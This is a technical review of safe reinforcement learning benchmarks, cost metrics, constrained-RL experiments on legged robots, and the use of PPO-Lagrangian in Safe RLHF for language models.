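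The uncertainty in a score also depends on the number of random seeds. With two seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent of the average score in each direction. This fell to 40 per cent with three seeds and 22 per cent with five. Ray and colleagues used three seeds in 2019, as did Liu and colleagues for DSRL. If the same uncertainty applied to Safety-Gymnasium, an average return of 20 from three seeds would have a confidence interval of 12 to 28. Many of the gaps between methods in the published tables are smaller than that range.

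Faster simulation does not make exploration safer. At 50 commands per second, a physical robot would need almost four months of continuous operation to complete 500 million steps. The simulator also lacks some types of collision that ordinary MuJoCo supports. On five of the eight tasks, no tested method learned anything useful from camera images alone, even without a constraint.

### Use and maintenance in 2026

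In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues still called Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used suite of its kind. They also list two suites from 2025 that cover other areas. HASARD tests learning from images in a first-person game, and SafeOR-Gym covers operations research problems such as production planning.

There is less evidence that these libraries are maintained than that they are used. OmniSafe's comparison with other libraries is still dated 2024. In October 2026, the Python Package Index listed only one release of DSRL, version 0.1.0. The lack of later releases matters less for DSRL, a collection of fixed recordings, than it would for a simulator, and researchers have continued to use it. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, tests its method on the 38 DSRL tasks.

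The move to graphics processors has also produced more versions of the same algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues rewrote seven safe methods in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing, so that all training runs on the graphics processor. Their PPO-Lagrangian is a different program from the ones in SafePO and OmniSafe, and nobody can compare its scores directly with those of the other two until someone runs all three on the same tasks.

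## What the cost scores measure and what they leave out

Running every method in one library makes the scores easier to compare, but a ranking also depends on what the scores measure. The suites measure different things, although most of them use the same terms.

| Suite | Cost of one step | How costs add up | Limit | Harm during training | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 0 or 1 | Plain sum per episode | 25 in its developers' experiments | Cost rate | Ignored |
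| safe-control-gym | Value of each constraint | No sum | Zero violation at every step | Violations plotted against training data on cart-pole | Constraint value shows the size of a violation |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | A cost for each collision, boundary crossing or similar event | Plain sum per episode | 25, 10 or 0.2, depending on the task | Outside its scope | No separate measure |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0 or 1 in the speed, Circle and hand tasks | Discounted in the definition, plain in the score tables | 25 | One chart | Ignored in those tasks |
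| GUARD | A cost for entering or touching a danger | Discounted in the definition | 0 | Cost rate | No separate measure |

Researchers usually report the return and episodic cost of the finished policy, and call it safe if the cost is no higher than 25. OmniSafe's developers do this too. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* gives all results for safe algorithms at a cost limit of 25, and the example script in *On-Policy Algorithms* loads a saved policy and tests it for one episode. In the 2023 version of the OmniSafe paper, Ji and colleagues also compared OmniSafe's versions of standard algorithms such as PPO with those in two other libraries on Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks, but they compared only the returns.

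### How the cost rate disappeared

Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate as their measure of safe exploration because they wanted it to cover everything the robot did during training, not just its behaviour in separate tests.

Gronauer adapted Safety Gym's ranking rule for Bullet-Safety-Gym in 2022 but dropped the cost rate. Under his version, a method that meets the cost limit ranks above one that does not, and methods that meet it are ranked by return. He wrote that safe exploration during training was outside the scope of his work, although researchers could use the suite to study it. His final tests ran without random variation in the robot's actions, so the scores may overstate how safe even the last training episodes were.

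The main tables in the Safety-Gymnasium paper cover finished policies, and none includes a cost rate. Ji and colleagues also sort the costs incurred during training in a chart, but it combines results from many tasks, so readers cannot tell from it how many unsafe steps a method took on a given task.

*GUARD* still reports the cost rate beside reward and cost. This matters for its two filter methods, which spend the first third of training on unconstrained TRPO to collect data for predicting costs. Suppose each episode has 90 unsafe steps in that phase and none afterwards. The finished policy has a cost of zero, but the average over all of training is 30 per episode. This may partly explain why GUARD's overall assessment of filters varies between passages. Krasowski and colleagues also counted violations during training in their comparison of shields, because a shield is largely meant to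 prevent them.

### Two runs with the same final score

Two training runs, each with 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, can end with the same return and the same cost even though one was much less safe than the other during the first half of training.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode, first 5,000 episodes | 100 | 25 |
| Cost per episode, last 5,000 episodes | 25 | 25 |
| Final episodic cost | 25 | 25 |
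| Unsafe steps during training | 625,000 | 250,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.0625 | 0.025 |

The two runs would look the same in a table of final scores, but the first has 375,000 more unsafe steps. For a physical robot that receives 50 commands per second, that is just over two hours of unsafe behaviour.

The cost rate can't replace the final cost either. A third run with a cost of 62.5 in every episode would have the same cost rate as the first, but its finished policy would be far over the limit.

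Gronauer's decision to ignore harm during training is reasonable if training stays in simulators. But Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium paper repeats, almost word for word, Ray and colleagues' forecast that training will move into the real world. If that forecast is right, the paper's main tables omit the harm that would matter most, which is the harm done during training.

The omission may also affect how researchers tune their methods. A researcher who raises the starting multiplier to make early training safer risks a lower return and gets no credit for the safer start in the final scores.

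### Averages and rare bad episodes

An average cost can hide rare but very bad episodes. Suppose one policy has 20 unsafe steps in every episode, while another has none in 96 per cent of episodes and 500 in the other 4 per cent, perhaps because the robot occasionally gets stuck in a hazard. Both have an average cost of 20 and meet the usual limit.

Ray and colleagues did not use tail-risk measures in their experiments, but they pointed out that a CMDP can include them. The second policy has a 4 per cent chance of a cost of 100 or more, so it violates a chance constraint that allows only 1 per cent. Its conditional value at risk for the worst 5 per cent of episodes is 400, because four fifths of these episodes cost 500 and the rest cost nothing. The first policy's conditional value at risk is 20.

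These measures need more data than an average does. In a test of only ten episodes, the second policy has a 66 per cent chance of having no bad episodes and scoring a perfect zero. It takes 113 episodes to bring that chance below 1 per cent, or about 4,600 if only one episode in a thousand is bad. Running that many episodes is easy in a fast simulator but slow on a physical robot. Training is harder too, because a batch of 30 episodes contains only one or two from the worst 5 per cent.

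### A graze and a crash

A cost of 0 or 1 per step measures how long a robot is unsafe, not how much harm it does. A robot that drives along the edge of a hazard for 30 steps gets a cost of 30, while one that hits a vase at full speed and bounces off may get a cost of 1. Ji and colleagues criticised Safety Gym for this, but some of their own tasks have the same problem. In the simplest hand task, a finger joint one degree outside its permitted range gets the same cost as one moved as far as it can go.

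The advantage of this kind of cost is its clear meaning. With a graded cost, someone would have to decide how many grazes are as bad as one crash, and constraints were supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

Separate costs with separate limits would avoid much of this difficulty. A designer could allow 25 steps of light contact per episode but only one hard collision in a thousand episodes. Safety Gym already reports its costs separately, but Ray and colleagues used a single signal in their experiments, which is 1 if anything unsafe happens. In PointButton1, the cost is therefore 1 whether the agent enters a hazard, touches a gremlin, presses the wrong button or does all three at once.

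The suite could report its existing costs separately without adding new environments. To distinguish a light touch from a hard impact with the same object, it would also have to record speed or force.

### The choice of limit

Ray and colleagues did not derive the cost limit of 25 from a safety requirement, and how strict it is depends on the length of an episode. In Bullet-Safety-Gym's Run tasks, every robot has a limit of 25, but episode lengths differ. The ball can spend 10 per cent of its 250 steps in violation, the car and the drone 5 per cent of their 500, and the ant 2.5 per cent of its 1,000.

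Researchers need a fixed limit to compare their results on a benchmark, and even an arbitrary limit tests whether a method can meet a target. But a slightly different limit can change the ranking, as the CarGoal1 scores showed.

GUARD's target of zero is easier to justify, but if every method misses it, a pass-or-fail rule cannot distinguish nearly safe methods from dangerous ones. Testing at several limits, as researchers do with DSRL, is more informative, provided they report each result separately so that readers can see how much return a method loses as the limit becomes stricter.

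### Discounted and plain costs

Many papers define the constraint with discounted costs but report plain sums. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step counts as 1 at the start of an episode, 0.99 one step later, and so on. Even if every step is unsafe, the total cannot exceed:

**1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.**

Ji and colleagues defined their constraint as a discounted sum of costs and trained with a discount factor of 0.99. In their tables, PPO has a cost of 960 on the Humanoid speed task, which is only possible with an undiscounted sum. Gronauer also trained with a discount factor of 0.99 and tested with undiscounted sums.

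If unsafe steps are spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, a discounted cost limit of 25 allows about 250 of them, ten times as many as a plain limit of 25. The discounted cost also depends on when the unsafe steps occur. Thirty unsafe steps at the start of an episode have a discounted cost of 26, which is over the limit, but at the end their cost is less than 0.002.

A Lagrangian method partly corrects for discounting if its multiplier responds to the undiscounted cost of whole episodes. But the policy still learns which actions to avoid from discounted estimates, in which a cost incurred 300 steps later counts for only about 5 per cent of its value. This probably matters little in the navigation tasks, where a robot can usually avoid a hazard shortly before reaching it. It would matter more if an early mistake caused harm much later, for instance if a drone used too much of its battery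 and could not get home.

### Newer ways of scoring

*Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes broader measures, with separate sets for training and testing because each phase reveals details that the other does not. It also adds estimates of statistical uncertainty to the test scores, since most published results at the time gave only a mean or median.

The safety probability in *SB-TRPO* partly solves the problem with averages, because a few perfect episodes cannot offset a bad one. However, it does not measure how bad the unsafe episodes are.

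In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues counted how often each method met its limit instead of averaging costs over tasks, so a low cost on one task cannot offset a violation on another. But this count covers only finished policies, so the two runs in the example above would get the same result.

Researchers could answer most of these objections by including four measures in a results table: the final return, the final cost for each kind of danger, the share of episodes above a serious threshold, and the cost rate. All four can be calculated from data a simulator can already record.

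### Who writes the cost function

All of these measures rely on the cost function including everything that matters. In Safety Gym, the robot can hit the vase in PointGoal1 and the pillar in the level 1 Push tasks at no cost. Safety Gym's designers did this to make these levels easier. But a robot that hits the vase in every episode can still have a perfect safety score, and so could a real robot whose designer forgot to include vases in the cost function. Neither the cost rate nor a tail-risk measure would reveal these collisions.

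A deeper objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that a constraint may only move a designer's mistakes from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues connect this objection with alignment, the problem of making a system behave as its user intends.

They replied that programs can learn costs from human judgements and that these costs should carry over between tasks. Researchers have since used this approach to learn costs for language models. Ray and colleagues also expect separate rewards and costs to make learning easier, because an algorithm given some of a problem's structure in advance has less to search through and usually needs less data.

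The first part of this reply is convincing, since a CMDP's cost doesn't have to be written by hand. But a learned cost can still leave things out. If nobody shows the human judges a broken vase, the learned cost may ignore vases too. The claim about transfer is also uncertain. A rule against hitting people stays the same in a new setting, but a network that has learned to recognise collisions with factory workers may not recognise one with a child in a kitchen.

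Ray and colleagues suggested training a robot on one task and then moving it to another with the same safety requirements. This would show whether the policy stays safe while it learns the new task, but not whether a learned cost function still works on that task. Researchers could test that in Safety Gym by hiding the built-in cost and asking people to judge episodes of the Goal task. They could then fit a cost function to these judgements, use it to train a robot on Push, and score the robot with the built-in cost.

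Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Safety-Gymnasium leaves out some kinds of safety constraints, such as the needs of people who work alongside AI systems. These needs are probably among the hardest to write as a cost function.

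## Whether the methods reached robots

Safety Gym and its successors test methods in simulation. Robotics researchers have tried similar methods on physical machines, mostly four-legged robots. Some of this work is much closer to the benchmarks than the rest, so this section sorts it into four grades.

| Grade | What the robot's developers used |
|---|---|
| Same code | Software from one of the suites or its companion libraries |
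| Same algorithm | A method that the suites test, such as a Lagrangian method, in a program of their own |
| Same formulation | A reward to maximise and costs with limits, as in a CMDP, but another way of solving the problem |
| General idea | Some separate treatment of safety, without cost limits in the training program |

The grades measure similarity, which doesn't prove influence. For example, researchers ran a Lagrangian method on a robot arm before Safety Gym existed. A high grade also doesn't show that a method is in regular use. All the robot experiments below, including those held outdoors, are laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers run a robot for minutes or hours and watch it closely. In routine use, a robot works every day for people who may know nothing about its training.

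### Learning on the robot itself

The robot arm experiment appears in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, which DeepMind published nine months before Safety Gym. A Sawyer arm with seven joints held a 5-centimetre cube and had to move it to a random target position. A camera viewed the scene from behind several obstacles, and the constraint required at least one of the cube's markers to be visible to it 95 per cent of the time. The policy received no camera image, only a signal for whether the cube was visible, so it had to learn by trial and error, apparently on the physical arm, where the obstacles hid the cube.

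For the first 200 training steps, the multiplier put all the weight on visibility. Once the arm met the 95 per cent visibility requirement, the weight on reaching the target rose and settled at about 80 per cent, with the other 20 per cent on visibility. The method therefore found a workable balance on hardware without a search over fixed weights. The experiment tested constrained learning but not safety, because losing sight of a cube does not harm anyone.

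The same paper describes a more demanding experiment with Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, but only in simulation. The robot had to walk at a minimum speed while using as little power as possible. With a target of 0.5 metres per second and a fixed weight of 0.003 on power, the robot stood still. With a weight of 0.0001, it exceeded the target by 0.26 metres per second and had a power penalty of 808 watts. With the Lagrangian method, it exceeded the target by 0.05 metres per second and had a power penalty of 143 watts.

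A physical Minitaur had already learned to walk in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which warns that falls quickly damage the hardware. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), Ha, Xu and colleagues say that the earlier experiment also needed hundreds of human interventions in a single training run, most of which they set out to remove.

Ha and colleagues limited the tilt of the robot's torso to 15 degrees forwards or backwards (pitch) and 30 degrees sideways (roll). At each step, the program calculates a safety margin:

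**margin = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|).**

Ha and colleagues used a Lagrangian method to train the robot under the constraint that the expected margin be zero or more. Suppose the robot has no roll and spends half its time at a pitch of 5 degrees and half at 20 degrees. The margins are then 10 and −5 degrees, which average 2.5, so this behaviour would satisfy a constraint on the overall average even though the robot tilts too far half the time.

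The robot also had to stay inside its training area, so it learned to walk forwards and backwards in the same session, with a separate policy for each direction. Before each episode, a simple program selected the direction that led back towards the centre.

On flat ground, the robot learned both gaits in about an hour and a half. Two of the three training runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two when the robot got stuck in a corner. The robot also learned to walk on a foam mattress in five and a half hours and on rubber doormats with crevices in four and a half. These surfaces required 20 to 30 manual resets, which Ha and colleagues attributed largely to the smaller training areas.

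The robot could fall during a run without needing a manual reset, because Ha and colleagues had written a routine by hand that stood it up again. They counted falls only in a separate set of simulated experiments, where the Lagrangian method learned to walk with about 40 falls, compared with more than 100 for the same algorithm without a constraint. The best fixed penalty led to fewer falls than the Lagrangian method, but finding it on a physical robot would have taken extra training runs and more falls.

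The results show that a constraint can reduce harm during learning, which is what safe exploration originally meant. Ha and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which keeps a memory of past experience, so it is one of the methods that Ray and colleagues had exempted from their pessimistic prediction in 2019. However, about 40 falls may be acceptable for a 7-kilogram robot, but not for a heavy humanoid or any robot that works near people.

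### Joint limits in simulated training

Most later studies applied the constraints during training in simulation and then ran the trained policy on a robot. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues at KAIST trained walking policies for six four-legged robots and one humanoid, using 11 constraints that included limits on joint angles, joint speeds, motor torques, body contact and foot slippage. They then ran policies on two physical robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah.

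Kim and colleagues argued that constraints save engineering work. Earlier walking robots often needed ten or more reward terms, and they write that finding the right weights often takes several months. A limit on foot speed or joint angle has a physical unit, and a program can read some limits directly from the robot's description file. Their system has only three reward terms, and they changed the weight of just one between robots.

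Constraints took less tuning in a small simulated example, where a robot already walked forwards but bumped its body, slipped and used the wrong gait. Kim and colleagues needed nine attempts to fix all three problems with penalties alone, using weights between 1 and 10,000, but only three with constraints, one per problem. An engineer who favours constraints may have tuned the penalties with less care, but the example does show a practical difficulty with penalties, since fixing the gait made the slippage slightly worse again.

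Kim and colleagues used interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) instead of a Lagrangian method. For costs C_k with limits d_k, it maximises:

**R(π) + Σ log(d_k − C_k(π)) / t.**

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a cost approaches its limit, so it acts as a barrier. The constant t, which was 100, sets how sharply the barrier rises. A cost 5 below its limit has an effective weight of 1 / (100 × 5) = 0.002. At 0.2 below the limit, the weight is 0.05, or 25 times as high.

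The logarithm is undefined when a policy's cost exceeds the limit, as an untrained policy's cost usually does. Kim and colleagues therefore set a temporary limit just above the current cost and lower it as the cost falls. If the real limit is 10 and the current cost is 60, the temporary limit is 60.2, and the barrier pushes the cost down strongly. When the cost reaches 55, the temporary limit becomes 55.2, and so on until the real limit applies. This works well in a simulator, but it allows large violations early in training.

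Raibo and Mini-cheetah walked over slippery hills, stairs, loose planks and piles of leaves without cameras. To check the constraints, Kim and colleagues recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo on outdoor routes. The costs were 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for torque, all below the limit of 0.025.

These limits are looser than they look. Each of the 12 joints contributes one twelfth of the cost, so a cost limit of 0.025 would allow one joint to exceed its torque limit in 30 per cent of steps. The measured torque cost of 0.002 means that some joint was over its limit for at most 2.4 per cent of the time, or about 36 seconds out of 25 minutes. The robot clearly satisfied the constraint as its designers had defined it, but that constraint limited only the average cost and still allowed individual violations.

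### PPO-Lagrangian in a robotics laboratory

Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) at ETH Zurich asked which constrained algorithm a robotics laboratory should choose. In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, they first compared five methods in simulation on ANYmal C, a four-legged robot. The robot had to follow speed commands on flat ground without moving any joint faster than 6 radians per second. The table gives the results of the best runs and the number of settings the paper lists for each method. The N in N-P3O and N-IPO stands for normalised.

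| Method | Reward | Violations per episode | Settings listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 24.96 | 533.44 | – |
| N-P3O | 24.13 | 0.49 | 1 |
| P3O | 24.13 | 0.96 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.68 | 0.99 | 5 |
| N-IPO | 24.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| CRPO | 22.28 | 0.96 | 5 |
| FOCOPS | 22.65 | 15.82 | 5 |

Constrained training removed almost all the violations and reduced reward very little, whereas in Safety Gym, PPO-Lagrangian's return was about three quarters lower than PPO's. The loss was probably smaller here because this constraint is easier to meet. A robot can usually follow a speed command with slower joint movements.

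Most differences between the constrained methods are smaller than the standard deviations, so the table does not show that N-P3O is safer than PPO-Lagrangian. N-P3O was easier to tune, however. It first puts reward and cost on the same scale, so a penalty weight of 1 gives them equal influence, and that setting worked at the first attempt. PPO-Lagrangian's first setting left the robot with a reward of only 1.69. Lee and colleagues had set the cost limit at zero, and because costs cannot be negative, the multiplier could only rise.

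The researchers trained a policy with N-P3O in simulation on rough ground, then ran it on a four-legged robot with wheels for feet. They compared it with PPO trained with conventional penalties. They deliberately set strict limits of 6 radians per second for joint speed (the hardware can manage about 8) and 75 newton metres for leg torque (the hardware can manage about 100).

Both robots crossed a block 20 centimetres high while commanded to move at 1 metre per second. The N-P3O policy slowed down before stepping off the block, while the PPO policy sped up and broke the limits more often. N-P3O still exceeded the joint speed limit in two short peaks, although its torque stayed within the limit in this test. When the robots walked sideways at full speed, N-P3O also violated the speed limit less often than PPO. Its tracking error was slightly lower (0.276 compared with 0.296 metres per second),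 but the difference was smaller than the variation.

This is good evidence that constrained training can change how a physical robot moves. It is weaker evidence that limits met in simulation will hold on hardware, because both policies broke the joint speed and torque limits at some point in the robot tests. Setting limits below the motors' real limits, as in this experiment, is a sensible precaution. The group's later conference paper, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), also evaluates five constrained algorithms.

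### Ending future rewards instead of adding a multiplier

Constrained algorithms usually train extra networks to predict future constraint violations. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) designed *CaT* ("constraints as terminations") to be simpler, with only a few changed lines in an ordinary PPO program. When the robot violates a constraint, the learning program reduces all the rewards it counts from that point on, as if the episode might have ended there, but the simulation continues.

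For each constraint, the program divides the violation by the largest one in recent experience and multiplies the result by a maximum probability p. It then multiplies the current and future rewards by 1 − δ, where δ is the highest of these values. Suppose p is 0.25 and a motor's torque exceeds its limit by half as much as in the worst recent case. Then δ is 0.125, and the rewards shrink to 87.5 per cent. After ten such steps, later rewards shrink to 26 per cent, so the robot has a strong incentive to return to the permitted range.

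Chane-Sane and colleagues use more than 60 constraint terms. They set p to 1 for dangerous events, such as the robot's body or knees hitting the ground. For most other constraints, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so the robot can explore at first. A simpler version that ended all future reward after any violation earned no reward, because the robot never got far enough to learn how to correct itself.

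In simulation on flat ground, the policy exceeded a torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for N-P3O, and its reward was about 15 per cent higher. These are averages over four training runs per method. N-P3O did very well in the ETH comparison, so its poorer result here is another sign that rankings depend on the task and the implementation.

Chane-Sane and colleagues then ran their policies on Solo-12, a physical four-legged robot, which climbed stairs, crossed a steep slope and got onto a high platform. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot's position on a known course, and a computer supplied the height of the ground around it, so the robot did not sense the obstacles itself. The learned movements worked on real hardware, but a robot outside the laboratory would also need to measure the terrain.

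### Recovery policies

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, 2022) uses a shield-like method that switches between two policies. A learner policy tries to complete the task. If it violates the safety constraints, a recovery policy takes control to keep the robot out of unsafe states, and returns control when no further violations are coming. This resembles the failsafe replacement that Krasowski and colleagues tested on simple simulated systems, although filtering a legged robot's actions is much harder.

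Kim and colleagues cite this method as an example of safe exploration for robots that train in the real world. They chose not to use such a method because "safe exploration is not important when the robot is trained in the simulation." Engineers who train in a simulator need a shield only if the finished policy might be unsafe, and many instead try to make the policy safe during training.

### How close the robots are to the benchmarks

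The table grades each study by the method used on the robot.

| Study | Robot | Constraint | Where the policy learned | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Value constrained model-free continuous control* | Sawyer arm | Visibility of a cube | Apparently on the arm | Same algorithm |
| Ha and colleagues | Minitaur | Torso tilt | On the robot | Same algorithm |
| Lee and colleagues | Wheeled-legged robot | Joint speed, torque and others | In simulation | Same algorithm |
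| Kim and colleagues | Raibo and Mini-cheetah | 11 limits on posture and movement | In simulation | Same formulation |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | Solo-12 | Joint limits, contact and walking style | In simulation | General idea |

The method of Chane-Sane and colleagues gets the lowest grade because its training program never uses a cost limit. Their paper starts from a constrained problem, but the designer controls safety through the probability p, which is more like a penalty weight than a cost limit.

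None of the five studies ran code from Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium or OmniSafe on its robot. Kim and colleagues built on a different public library of constrained algorithms, Safe-RL-Algos. The closest example of reusing a suite's code is the safe robot learning competition at IROS 2022, a large robotics conference. The competition built on safe-control-gym. As a research event, it shows that researchers outside a suite's own laboratory can work with it, but not that the suite is in routine use.

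The clearest direct link to Safety Gym is in work from ETH Zurich. Lee and colleagues tested the PPO-Lagrangian update in simulation, crediting it to OpenAI's Safety Gym paper, but then chose another method for their robot. Ha and colleagues don't cite Safety Gym. They took the Lagrangian method from older work on optimisation, so their high grade isn't evidence of the benchmark's influence.

The two groups that compared several methods also disagreed about P3O and IPO. The ETH group preferred P3O because IPO was sensitive to the choice of threshold, while Kim and colleagues preferred IPO because P3O settled close to the constraint limits and sometimes broke them. Each group had modified the algorithm it chose. Kim and colleagues also noted that CPO and IPO had been developed on benchmark tasks with only one or two constraints. CPO's computing time grew in proportion to the number of constraints,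 a weakness that cannot show up on a benchmark with a single cost signal.

The constraints also differ in kind, since those in the legged-robot studies apply to the robot's own joints, posture, gait and contact with the ground. They resemble the speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, where constrained methods also did well. The studies include nothing like the harder navigation tasks, so success with joint limits is little evidence that the methods could keep a robot away from people.

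Robotics researchers still draw on this literature. *ECO* (2026), which applies an energy constraint to humanoid walking, cites both Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, along with CPO, CRPO and P3O.

### Simulation in place of safe exploration

Researchers usually train walking robots in simulation and then transfer the learned behavior to the physical robot, a method called sim-to-real transfer. This avoids dangerous exploration because the falls during training happen in simulation and the physical robot does no further learning. Lee and colleagues call training directly on hardware with the usual algorithms "both impractical and hazardous".

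Because no simulator is exact, engineers usually add domain randomisation. Kim and colleagues varied motor friction, ground friction, sensor noise, control delays and the shape of the feet, among other things. Engineers don't know the real robot's exact properties, but a policy that works across these variations is more likely to work on it.

Most laboratories handle physical limits with penalties in the reward. The conventional version in the ETH study, for example, squares the amount by which each joint exceeds its limit and multiplies the result by a weight of 0.01 for torque, 0.1 for speed and 10 for position. Because the units differ, comparing the weights does not establish which limit matters most, and an engineer has to adjust them by trial and error. Lagrangian methods were meant to solve this problem of fixed weights.

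Conventional control then adds protection on the robot itself. On Solo-12, a simple controller converts the policy's commands into motor torques, and engineers set it to respond softly so that the legs absorb impacts. Ha and colleagues filtered rapid changes out of Minitaur's commands because random exploration would otherwise have worn out the motors. These measures protect the hardware whatever the policy has learned, but they don't stop a robot from walking into something.

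The amount of data needed is a strong argument for simulation. Kim and colleagues report results after 1.6 billion training steps. Their policies send 100 commands per second, so a single physical robot would have to walk continuously for about 185 days to collect as much experience. In the simulator, the main phase of training took about 24 hours on one desktop graphics card. Even a perfectly safe exploration method would not make training on a physical robot attractive. Minitaur needed far less experience, but it learned only to walk in fixed directions on one surface at a time.

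In 2020, Ha and colleagues argued that robots need to practise on real surfaces that are hard to simulate. They chose a mattress and doormats for this reason, and a policy trained on flat ground could not walk on either. Three years later, the robots Raibo and Mini-cheetah walked on soft and unstable ground after training only on simulated hills, steps and stairs. This weakens the 2020 argument but doesn't disprove it, because the robots and surfaces were different.

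The evidence from walking robots goes against the forecast by Ray and colleagues that training would move into the real world. Simulation made safe exploration largely unnecessary in the studies at KAIST, ETH Zurich and Toulouse, where constraints were useful mainly for describing the desired movement. But legged robots are a favourable case for simulation, because their designers know the masses and motors, and a fall in the simulator is easy to detect. None of these experiments involves people or the very complex systems on which Ray and colleagues based their forecast.

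Simulation also helps only as long as the robot learns there. A robot that had to keep learning after delivery, for example to adapt to worn motors or a new building, would explore among real objects. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't enforce hard constraints and that exploration makes violations inevitable during training. They call for stricter methods where safety is critical.

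## Whether the methods reached large language model training

In 2019, Ray and colleagues listed question-answering systems among the machines that need safety constraints, so that they do not give misleading answers about medical emergencies. In 2023, the Peking University group behind Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe trained a small chatbot with PPO-Lagrangian, one of the five algorithms in the original Safety Gym comparison. It is much harder to establish whether companies train their largest models in a similar way.

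### Separate labels for help and harm

In RLHF, the language model is the policy, and its actions make up a response to a user's prompt. Nobody can write a formula for a good response, so developers ask people to compare pairs of responses and fit a reward model to their choices. They then train the language model to earn a higher score from the reward model.

Comparing two responses becomes difficult when the more helpful one is also more harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers in full, while another refuses and points out the legal risks. An annotator who can pick only one has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and not all annotators will weigh them the same way.

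Dai and colleagues therefore collected separate judgements:

1. Annotators label each response as safe or unsafe. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. They rank responses to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness.
3. A program fits a reward model to the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model to the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
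4. The language model trains for a higher reward while a Lagrangian method keeps its average cost within a limit.

Asking annotators to judge helpfulness and safety separately gave cleaner data than asking for a single overall preference, although they still disagreed about a third of the time. They agreed on 69.00 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 66.53 per cent of safety judgements, compared with 61.65 per cent of overall preferences. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90 per cent of the separate labels but less than 80 per cent of the combined ones.

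### A cost function learned from people

The Safe RLHF cost model is a working example of the learned costs that Ray and colleagues had suggested. It gives each response y a number C(y), and the probability that people find response w more harmful than response l is:

**σ(C(w) − C(l)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).**

Rankings alone cannot support a cost limit, because only the difference between two costs matters. Adding 10 to every cost would leave all the probabilities the same. Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to fix the zero point. With s = +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, training minimises:

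**−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w C(w)) − log σ(s_l C(l)).**

The last two terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. If two responses have costs of 2 and −1, the model gives a 95 per cent probability that the first is more harmful, an 88 per cent probability that the first is harmful, and a 73 per cent probability that the second is harmless.

Both kinds of data were necessary. When Dai and colleagues used an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less.

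On test data from all three rounds of the project, a combined cost model ranked 70.44 per cent of response pairs the same way the annotators did. It correctly classified 85.83 per cent of responses as safe or unsafe. A language model can therefore satisfy the constraint and still give harmful answers that the cost model scores too low.

Other researchers can reuse such a model without collecting new labels. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Peking University group's published reward and cost models, each with seven billion parameters, to train Pythia-70m, a language model about a hundred times smaller. Reusing the models is convenient for testing an algorithm, but it doesn't test the 2019 conjecture that a learned cost transfers to new tasks, because the task is still to answer prompts.

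### The constraint and the multiplier

Dai and colleagues first wrote down a hard constraint, under which every response to every prompt must have a cost of zero or less. They considered this too difficult for reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average:

**maximise E[R(y)], subject to E[C(y)] + d ≤ 0.**

Here d is a safety margin, so a larger d makes the constraint stricter, unlike the cost limit in Safety Gym.

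Harmful responses are harder to detect from the average cost here than unsafe steps are in the robot benchmarks, because a response can have a negative cost. In Safety Gym, a safe step has a cost of zero, so it can't offset an unsafe one. But if nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets the constraint when d is zero even though the tenth response is clearly harmful. A margin of 0.5 would catch this case, but a larger number of very safe responses could still offset the harmful one.

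The multiplier λ works much as it does for robots, adjusting to the average cost of recent responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and training favours the one with the highest R − λC.

| Response | Reward | Cost | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 1 | −3 |
| Careful answer without them | 2 | −1 | 2.1 | 3 | 5 |
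| Refusal | 0 | −2 | 0.2 | 2 | 6 |

The careful answer scores highest with any multiplier between one third and 2. If the multiplier is above 2, the model learns to refuse, just as the cleaning robot with a heavy penalty learned to stand still. A Lagrangian method reduces this risk because the multiplier falls once the average cost is within the limit.

*BeaverTails* (2023), the group's paper on its safety data, identifies the algorithm as PPO-Lagrangian. By the grades used for robots, this is the same algorithm as in the benchmarks, but it is used for a different problem. The constraint is meant to make the finished model safe. Harmful responses during training reach only the reward and cost models and the researchers, so exploration hurts no user.

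### What three rounds of training achieved

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. They ran the whole procedure three times and named the resulting models Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model with adversarial prompts (red-teaming) and added the successful ones to the training prompts.

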